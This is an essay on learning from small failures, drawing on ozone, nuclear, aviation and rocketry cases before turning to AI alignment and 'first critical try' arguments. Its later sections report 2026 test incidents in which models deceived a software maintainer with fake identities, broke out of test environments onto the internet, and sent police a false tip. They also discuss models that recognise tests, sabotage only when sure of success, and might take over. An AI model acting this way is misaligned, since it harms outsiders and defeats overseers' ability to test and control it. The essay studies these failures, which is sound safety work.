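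The danger from CFCs was real. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that it would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. Foresight and a timely observation together seem to have prevented that loss. Recovery is slow because CFCs can last for a century, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close until about 2066.

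### Can caution prevent learning?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that too much foresight could make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked what he called trial without error, the rule that nobody may try a new thing until they have shown that it will do no harm. People usually find out whether something is harmful by trying it, so if they must know the result first, Wildavsky wrote, they "cannot do anything at all". The rule also lets old dangers go on killing people while safer replacements wait for approval.

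Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent harm, with resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, learn from it and recover. He thought anticipation suited dangers that people could predict with confidence and knew how to prevent. For other dangers, he preferred many small trials and plenty of spare money, skill and knowledge for dealing with whatever went wrong.

A regulator in 1930 who demanded proof that CFCs were harmless would have kept poisonous refrigerants in people's kitchens. No test available at the time could have revealed the threat to the ozone layer, because nobody understood the chemistry for another 40 years. The regulator would also have had to refuse every other substitute, since no manufacturer could have proved that its product had no unknown effects.

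Too many precautions can also distract from the important ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, had issued so many requirements that inspectors had trouble tracking those that mattered most. Morone and Woodhouse cite Wildavsky's advice that the commission should order only the design changes that plants needed.

Wildavsky's argument depends on people surviving their errors and noticing them in time. Morone and Woodhouse set the same two conditions for trial and error, that the consequences be bearable and that clear evidence of them arrive fairly soon. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, and a new drug would save 400 of them. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the drug has a hidden fault, which would kill 2,000 people before doctors withdrew it. During five more years of testing, 2,000 people would die whom the drug could have saved,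 while releasing it now would kill 100 on average, so waiting is more dangerous. But if the treatment were a live virus that spread by itself, nobody could withdraw it. If the fault would then kill 50 million people, going ahead would kill 2.5 million on average.

The biologists of the 1970s banned the trials that might have caused unbearable harm but carried on with thousands of others, and learned from the results which bans they could lift. Wildavsky's objection applies most strongly to rules that stop small trials along with large ones.

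It is harder to know beforehand which trials are small. The engineers who first put CFCs into refrigerators would have called it a very small trial, with good reason. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that it was largely by chance that manufacturers had used compounds of chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. If they had chosen bromine, he thought, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

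## Whether tests and near misses can replace disasters

Wildavsky's advice to run many small trials works only if small failures teach people how to prevent large ones. The neglected warnings Turner describes suggest that small failures can teach this. But Downer doubts that people will recognise a warning in time, and Petroski fears that overcoming small problems makes engineers overconfident.

A small failure can improve safety as much as a large one if both have the same mechanism, somebody notices the small one, and somebody with enough authority then changes the design or the rules. If any of these conditions is not met, a field can have thousands of small failures and still be unprepared for the large one.

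### When the small failure has a different mechanism

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands to the east and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September.

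The designers had made a mistake about lithium. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of it. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it turns into helium and tritium, a heavy kind of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. More than half of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would be inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

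This also produces tritium (³H) and a neutron that can cause further reactions. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than its designers thought.

The first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, had burned liquid deuterium and contained no lithium fuel, so the designers could not have learned about lithium-7 by repeating that test. A laboratory test with slow neutrons would not have helped either, because the reaction needs neutrons with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy. Fusion produces neutrons with as much as 14 million, and an experiment with neutrons that fast could have revealed the reaction in a small sample without hurting anyone. A very small test can therefore reveal a danger, as long as it includes the condition that causes it. De Havilland's Comet test was misleading even though it used a full-size section of cabin.

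Many companies have assumed that small accidents and large ones have the same causes. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, who wrote in 1931 that for every accident that caused a serious injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid, and many have concluded that preventing enough of the harmless events at the bottom will also prevent the serious injury at the top.

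Heinrich's ratio referred to 330 accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. The reasoning is sound for a worker who keeps slipping on the same oily floor, because luck determines whether he bruises an elbow or fractures his skull, and mopping the floor prevents both. It fails when a firm adds together accidents of different kinds. A refinery might have 300 slips and 3 gas leaks in a year. If its managers halve the slips, they can report about half as many incidents, but an explosion is as likely as before.

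The panel that examined BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion found that the company had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, on the day it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

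National figures also suggest that minor and fatal accidents can have different causes. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2009 and 2019. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Employers reporting fewer minor injuries may explain some of this difference, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of minor to fatal accidents.

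A theoretical argument also supports Heinrich. Frosch's *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure* models a machine or an organisation as a branching network in which each link has the same probability p of failing. A few connected failures make a small accident, and a chain of failures that reaches the centre makes a catastrophe. If z links meet at every point, a catastrophe becomes possible in a very large network once p exceeds 1/(z − 1), which is one half when three links meet. Near that threshold, accidents of all sizes occur, and small ones greatly outnumber large ones, as in Heinrich's pyramid.

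But this model assumes the disputed point. All its links are alike, so a catastrophe consists of the same failures as a small accident, only more of them. Frosch calls it a "toy model" and says it needs testing against data from real systems. Madsen's work on coal mines provides a little of that data. Miners did learn something from minor accidents, though apparently much less than from a death.

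### When nobody notices

Airlines now have so few accidents that they have to learn mainly from near misses. In an LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, Downer calculates that at the accident rate of 1929, modern airlines would have almost twenty fatal crashes a day. Some near misses are obvious. In 1989 a Boeing 747 coming in to land at Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel by a few feet, and guests ran screaming into the street. But an air traffic controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may come just as close to a disaster without knowing it.

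People can also see the signs for years without understanding them. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, rust and boric acid kept clogging the radiation monitors' filters, and staff kept replacing them. In March 2002, a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel tilted while workers were repairing it. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel beside the nozzle. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick was left to hold in water at 150 times atmospheric pressure.

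The same plant had already had a near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. The manufacturer did not warn its other customers. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there made the same mistake.

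### Turning near misses into estimates

In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to look for such warnings systematically. Using a method called accident precursor analysis, analysts start with something that went wrong and estimate how likely it was to lead to an accident.

Suppose a plant loses grid power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. Only the other generator or a steam-driven pump can now prevent core damage. If that generator fails once in 50 attempts and the pump once in 20, and they fail independently, the event has one chance in 1,000 of ending in core damage. Analysts calculate this probability for every such event, add up the results and divide by the total reactor-years of operation. Ten events like this one in 500 reactor-years would give 0.01 / 500, or one accident in 50,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged.

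The programme's first report, published in 1982, covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents with severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, many times more than the one per 20,000 that the government's Reactor Safety Study had predicted in 1975. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) puts the actual rate of accidents with core melting at about one per 5,000 reactor-years worldwide up to 2012, and one per 2,000 in the early years. The precursor estimate was therefore probably too high, at least for later reactors, but it correctly indicated that the official figure was too low.

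The hole at Davis-Besse is perhaps the best example of a near miss leading to the kind of safety changes that a disaster would. Analysts later estimated that the plant's condition over a year carried about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The commission ordered inspections of the vessel heads at similar reactors, many owners replaced theirs, and the programme found nothing as serious in the next twenty years. Regulators acted on the hole well before analysts had finished the calculation, so it deserves only part of the credit. It was mainly useful for comparing the hole with hundreds of lesser faults that also needed attention.

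The estimates are only as good as the analysts' knowledge of how the rest of the accident might unfold. Benjamin and colleagues reassessed the space shuttle's risk using what NASA had learned by the end of the programme. They found that just before the loss of Challenger in 1986, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. Engineers knew that hot gas was leaking past the rubber O-rings in the booster rockets, but they underestimated the danger because earlier flights had survived it. An analyst who shared their view would have given each leak too low a score.

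### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, an official helicopter route along the Potomac River. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a landing airliner, or less if it strayed from the river bank. This one was at about 278 feet. Its crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, but according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), they had not positively identified it.

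Near misses with the same mechanism had been happening for years. Michigan Public (2025) reported that NTSB investigators counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners in 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one in every 62. The NTSB counted an encounter as close if the aircraft were within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these encounters, about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

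*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony to Congress by the board's chairwoman, cites radar data going back to 2018. Each month, helicopters on Route 4 and a neighbouring route came within 1,000 feet of an airliner about 66 times, and within 500 feet between five and six times. The FAA had this data but had not used it to track such encounters.

The FAA could have used near misses at Reagan Airport to make a rough estimate of how often a helicopter and an airliner would collide there. Encounters within 1,000 feet were almost 12 times as common as those within 500 feet. If every further halving of the distance also makes encounters 12 times rarer, a helicopter and an airliner will pass within about 60 feet of each other, close enough to collide, about once in 25 years. If each halving makes them only eight times rarer, it will happen about once in eight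 years. This estimate is very crude, partly because pilots who see each other turn away. But as The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* points out, a national system that lost one major airliner every 50 years would be the safest in history. By either estimate, two helicopter routes near one airport would lead to losses at least twice as often as that.

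Some of the danger was hard to see in the data that people did examine. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. From 2011 to 2024, helicopters near the airport set off at least one such instruction a month. But the system does not give these instructions during the last 900 feet of a descent, because it would raise too many false alarms there. The industry's shared safety database relied on these instructions, so it showed some risk a few miles away and none beside the runway. The Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alert in an airliner, though one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

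Pilots had warned the FAA about the danger since at least 1991, when one wrote, "Here is an accident waiting to happen." In 2013 a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area as the later collision. A group of the airport's tower controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and made further proposals in later years. Members of the group told investigators that senior managers never explained why they hadn't acted on the proposals. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused on the grounds that "hotspots" were for aircraft moving on the ground.

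FAA software that automatically picked out risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter could pass just below an airliner without breaking one.

The New Atlantis partly defends the officials by arguing that an agency cannot act on every warning. This is a fair point about a single pilot's letter, but it is less convincing when hundreds of encounters, several reporting systems and the tower's own controllers all point to the same stretch of river. The remedy was also easy to carry out. The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision and took that section of the route off its charts 44 days later, so it could presumably have done the same after the near miss in 2013.

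The collision killed 67 people and led to the route being moved, but it has not guaranteed that the FAA will act on the many other changes the NTSB wanted. These included better collision-warning equipment in aircraft and a public database of close encounters. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, an article for the aviation site AVweb, that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including one about equipment that would let pilots see the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Skores (2026), in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*, describes another close call, a year and a half after the collision.

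### How fast small failures make a system safer

In the early 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of several kinds of machine against their running time. Although the machines were very different, their failure rates fell in much the same way as engineers found faults and corrected them:

C = K·T^(−a)

C is the number of failures per hour so far, T is the total operating time of all the machines, and K depends on how unreliable they were at first. The exponent a measures how quickly they improve. It is zero if nobody corrects the faults, and usually between about 0.3 and 0.6 if engineers work hard to correct them. This reliability growth model describes a pattern in past data, so a particular machine may not follow it.

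To make C ten times smaller, T must grow by a factor of 10^(1/a), which is about 316 when a = 0.4. The total number of failures, C times T, then grows by a factor of about 32.

| Exponent a | Experience needed for a tenfold improvement | Growth in the total number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 215 times |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 4.6 times |

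If a new type of pump fails 10 times in its first 1,000 hours and a is 0.4, its makers will need 316,000 hours to get the average down to one failure per 1,000 hours. By then the pumps will have failed about 316 times. (The current rate will be somewhat better than the average, which still includes the bad early months.)

Rockets have improved faster than this, at least at first. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28 per cent of their first few launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all their launches up to 1999. For the four systems they studied most closely, the chance of losing the vehicle halved about every 40 flights, because engineers tried to remove the cause of each failure as soon as it appeared. The improvement slowed once engineers had dealt with the worst unforeseen problems.

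Engineers can avoid some failures by starting from an older design. The American Thor rocket failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. The builders of its successor, Delta, replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and only one of Delta's first five launches failed. But a change can undo earlier progress. In the 1990s, a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. Much more debris then struck the shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 per cent.

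The pace depends first on exposure, the amount of use in which faults can appear. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours a year, so it could go from 1 million hours to 316 million in under eleven years. A fleet of 100 would need more than a thousand years. Engineers can add exposure by running machines day and night on a test bench, or by loading them more heavily than in normal use. Heavier loading helps only if it makes the machines fail in the same way as normal use does.

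Exposure is wasted if nobody detects the faults. If mechanics notice only one fault in ten, they will need roughly ten times as much use to find the same number. Even after a fault is found, the danger remains until someone fixes it. At Washington, data from airlines took three to six months to appear in the shared safety database. That was slow, but the delay in dealing with the route mattered far more. If helicopters came within 500 feet of airliners as often in the years after the 2013 near miss as they did later, they did so more than 700 times between then and the collision.

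The model also assumes that people can survive the failures and carry on. Benjamin and colleagues count three reactor accidents with core melting in 15,080 reactor-years. If engineers learned only from meltdowns, and a were 0.4, a tenfold improvement would take nearly 4.8 million reactor-years and about 92 more meltdowns. With 400 reactors running, that would take about 12,000 years. Nuclear engineers therefore have to learn from smaller faults, such as stuck valves and rusty filters, and they can do so because a plant usually survives them. If a technology's first serious fault destroyed the plant and killed everyone who knew how to build another, there would be no second failure to plot on Duane's graph.

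## Whether AI alignment can mature without a disaster

Some AI researchers worry that their field may face a critical try, an attempt whose failure would leave nobody able to learn from it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made this argument in a list of reasons for alarm published in June 2022. At some point, he wrote, engineers will run an AI system able to kill everyone on Earth, and if its aims are wrong, nobody will be left to correct them. He accepted that engineers can first gather plenty of information from weaker systems, and he thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a century which ideas were sound.

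### The first system that could win

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties the idea of a first critical try to the moment when an AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in taking over the world if it tried. Until then, people are safe because no system can defeat them, but afterwards their safety depends on the system choosing not to take over. This moment may pass unnoticed, and each more powerful system that follows may be another critical try.

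A group of systems could also have this advantage. Carlsmith thinks people might be able to stop any single system from getting it if they spread power widely and strengthen their defences. He is less hopeful about stopping a group, because people would probably use some powerful systems to guard against others, and those systems might join the ones they were meant to guard against.

A try can be critical without being dangerous. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they could not learn from a fatal mistake. So Yudkowsky also has to show that failure is likely.

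One of his main reasons is that the conditions that make an experiment safe also make it different from the real situation. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares alignment to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars by first lending them ten dollars. A thief who wants the billion will return the ten. Similarly, engineers can experiment safely only on systems that can't yet defeat them, and a system that can defeat them may behave differently.

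Yudkowsky doesn't think building many smaller systems first avoids the problem. French and German soldiers fought many times in 1940, but France could lose the war only once. Its generals had studied the previous war carefully and applied its lessons by building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected any attack there to be slow, and the German army came through it.

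### Two lost spacecraft

Yudkowsky's other main examples are Mars probes, which engineers could not physically reach after launch. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fade. Its designers had made it possible to change the software by radio in case something needed correcting. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software for pointing the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction.

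Viking 1 shows that a repair system offers little protection against its own faults. For example, an AI company might plan to retrain any model that misbehaves, but this would not help much if the fault made the model good at evading retraining.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes, and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no ground test had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. The loss shows that engineers can understand a machine very well and still not test it under the condition that destroys it.

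Tests might have revealed both faults, but only if somebody had first thought of them among thousands of other possibilities. Controllers could perhaps have loaded the Viking update into a copy of the lander's computer on Earth, and engineers could have measured how much vapour leaked past the valve over 11 months.

Yudkowsky accepts that neither loss was a critical try for the field, since NASA survived both and went on to build more probes. Viking only partly supports his argument, because both Viking landers had landed safely in 1976, on NASA's first attempts to land on Mars.

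### How much has to carry over

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but disagreed that people can learn nothing about it beforehand from experiments and failures. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, complained that talk of a first critical try played down the importance of trial and error on non-critical tries.

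Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people learn something from earlier systems. His example is NASA, which would have done far worse without its earlier probes but still lost Mars Observer. In a comment on the essay, Marks restated his view that each level of capability carries some chance of a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. That work includes studying their faults, making the rest of the world harder to attack, and getting the systems to do safety research. How much it helps depends on how long people have the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones.

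Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions where the stakes are lower. However, three Apollo astronauts had already died in a fire on the ground before the landing. Carlsmith also suggests that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that, which would require some systems to try before they were capable enough to succeed.

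So both sides think that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, but they disagree about how much carries over and whether it will be enough. A rough calculation shows that small differences in how reliably faults are fixed can matter a lot. Suppose the first system able to defeat its makers could go wrong in 40 ways, and work on weaker systems has a 95 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance of fixing all 40 is then only 13 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if the chance of fixing each fault is 99 per cent, and to 96 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent.

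Some of the remaining faults might be harmless. If only one in ten would be fatal, people would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving even in the first case. Nobody knows the real numbers, which helps explain why people who agree about how the danger works can disagree so much about its size.

There may also be several critical tries. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this because each generation of AI will help to build the next. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he notes that two tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, would more likely than not include a failure (the chance is 56 per cent). He suggests testing systems in conditions very close to real use, so that the critical try differs less from the tests, and adding monitoring and backups, so that a failure does less harm. Early reactor builders used containment for much the same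 purpose, to limit the harm from a failure.

### An easy problem with only one try

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a graph of how hard alignment might turn out to be. One of the easier possibilities on it is that alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, has written that he expects engineers to succeed if they only need to train away faults that are easy to detect.

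An essay written in response, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that people would probably die even if the problem were no harder than that. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. Pumps stand still, so they had never needed brakes. Cugnot's vehicle had none either, and he reportedly crashed it into a wall. Later engineers found such vehicles easy enough to build, but an engineer in 1765 whose life depended on the first one having no serious fault would have been in great danger.

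In the AI version, a company aligns a model that is not quite powerful enough to be dangerous, then builds a stronger one. The old methods fail on the new model in ways that a little tinkering would fix, but the model passes the safety tests and escapes before anyone can fix them. A company might also know how to make its model safe but skip the work to stay ahead of a competitor.

Some readers replied that Olah's graph may already allow for this. If it ranks problems by the total effort needed to solve them, including any extra effort because there is only one try, then a steam-engine problem is manageable by definition. Another reader pointed out that developers will train many smaller models of similar design first, and that the possibility of a new fault at each step doesn't make one likely.

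That seems a fair objection to the essay's claim that people would probably die, but not to its claim that an easy problem can be dangerous. Bridge designers also worked up from smaller bridges of nearly the same design, and sometimes found out too late that a new factor had begun to matter. Cugnot's brakes are perhaps a weaker example than steam boilers, which burst for decades before experiments showed why. People already knew that a heavy wagon needs a way to slow down on hills, so Cugnot could have borrowed the idea.

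### Failures that everyone survived

In 2026 AI companies and testers had several failures in which models took unauthorised actions but did little damage. The most serious happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, while it was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

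Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 1 of 35. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs combined, but by the rule of three their true rate could still be nearly 7 per cent, so this result doesn't show that they were safe.

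AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the bridge designers' mistake of treating past success as evidence that the next design would be safe. Nobody had instructed the models not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that the instruction was needed.

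The danger was already known in theory. AISI describes deception in pursuit of a goal as something that had been largely theoretical until recently. The incident mainly made it a danger that testers had to guard against. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block a forbidden action as it happens.

People learned more from the follow-up experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet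 access.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models the researchers tested also often attacked in circumstances where they had said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and did when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Even so, the tests, which hurt no one, suggest that a model's answers about how it should behave are poor evidence of how it will behave in the middle of a long task.

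The July incident also gives some support to Carlsmith's hope that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it, since the model's false identities did not persuade the maintainer. But people can learn only from the attempts they notice, which are likely to be the clumsier ones.

### How late people noticed

AISI noticed its incident fairly quickly. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. But they found it through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

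Other failures took longer to discover. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had gained access to outside systems.

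The first search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found them in August, while preparing material for an outside reviewer, and discovered a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet.

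In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had asked a small model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms. The model used a police form to send an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

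| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | How long it took to come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude enters an outside system during a test | January | about seven months |
| Earliest of the three similar incidents that Anthropic found first | April | about three months |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | about two months, including the time taken to report it |
| Mythos 5 targets real people during AISI's test | from 25 July | three days |

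These delays are similar to the three to six months that American airlines' data took to reach the industry's shared safety database. But an airliner design stays in service for decades, so a late lesson is still useful. By contrast, the January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had already built Mythos 5 by the time it found the incident.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's response to what it found, a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic was right not to rely on the models behaving well, but these measures only limit the damage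 a badly behaved model can do, without making it behave better.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model, unlike a bridge, may behave better because engineers are testing it. Kokotajlo imagines a spacecraft whose software has a setting that is always on during tests and off only when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other parts of the program, and nobody can read the code to find out how. Engineers could test the spacecraft for years without learning whether it was safe to fly.

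Suppose a company puts a model through 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. By the rule of three, the company can be fairly confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3 per cent of the time. If the model recognises 950 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 50 count, and the limit rises to 6 per cent. If it recognises all 1,000, the company learns nothing about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

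Models' ability to recognise tests already makes the evidence harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the result. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in that experiment, but the researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

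The answer matters for the argument about critical tries. If training caused the difference, engineers found a fault in one model and corrected it in the next, as they do with aircraft. If the models only became better at spotting tests, the fault may still be there and be harder to find.

A model can also wrongly conclude that it is in a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned, often on poor grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of the exercise. In the reconstruction, for example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. Similarly, when Anthropic replayed one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions even after researchers made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, though it acknowledged a greater chance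 of real harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. That seems sensible, because the model could reason the same way in real use. Bad behaviour in a test is thus more informative than good behaviour, much as one crack in a test section tells engineers more than many clean tests.

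In an earlier study of three Anthropic models, AISI found no cases in which they sabotaged safety research, but it warned that sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss such sabotage. If so, early failures would become rarer as models became better at judging their chances, and engineers could mistake this for progress. Clumsy attempts, which Carlsmith hopes to catch, would then occur only for a limited time.

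### Short-lived designs and cheap copies

Airliners became reliable partly because manufacturers kept refining the same basic design. AI companies replace their models within months, and Kokotajlo points out that they often combine many changes in a new model after testing them separately or on a small scale. A fault that engineers removed from one model may return in the next, and a training method that worked before may stop working. A year of experience with AI is therefore less useful than a year with a single type of aircraft.

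AI engineers can copy a model for almost nothing. On Duane's graph, making failures ten times rarer may take 316 times as much operating experience. A company running 10,000 copies of a model could go from 1,000 hours of experience to 316,000 in 32 hours.

Engineers can also replay an AI model's failure. AISI's researchers could return Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack, change one thing and run it again as often as they liked. They could also read the model's written reasoning, though its bad justifications made this a less reliable guide to what had gone wrong. The investigators of Flight 243 could only infer where the fuselage first tore.

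Testing many copies of a model helps only if the tests include the condition that causes the failure. If ten thousand copies all recognise the same test as a test, their results provide very little evidence. Engineers also cannot safely give a model a real chance to defeat them to see whether it would.

### What sets the pace

If safety knowledge can come mostly from theory and experiment, AI might greatly speed up alignment. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that engineers could finish an adequate design before anyone builds a dangerous system. Bridge builders don't need to build the same bridge 100 times to know that it is safe, and physicists correctly worked out before the first atomic explosion that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Nine years later, however, bomb designers underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test by a factor of two and a half. Theory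 can settle a critical safety question in advance if it accounts for every factor that matters.

AI has already made one kind of theoretical work much faster. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

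A proof covers only the property that somebody has stated. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. To prove that a system is aligned, engineers would need a precise statement of what it means for the system to pursue the aims its users intend, and nobody has written one that they could check a large model against.

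Proofs could still help make the software used to contain a model more secure. But in the four incidents Anthropic investigated, someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and AISI had connected its own test on purpose. Proving that the software had no memory errors would not have prevented any of these incidents. Someone would also have had to specify that the test must not reach the internet and check that the real setup met that requirement.

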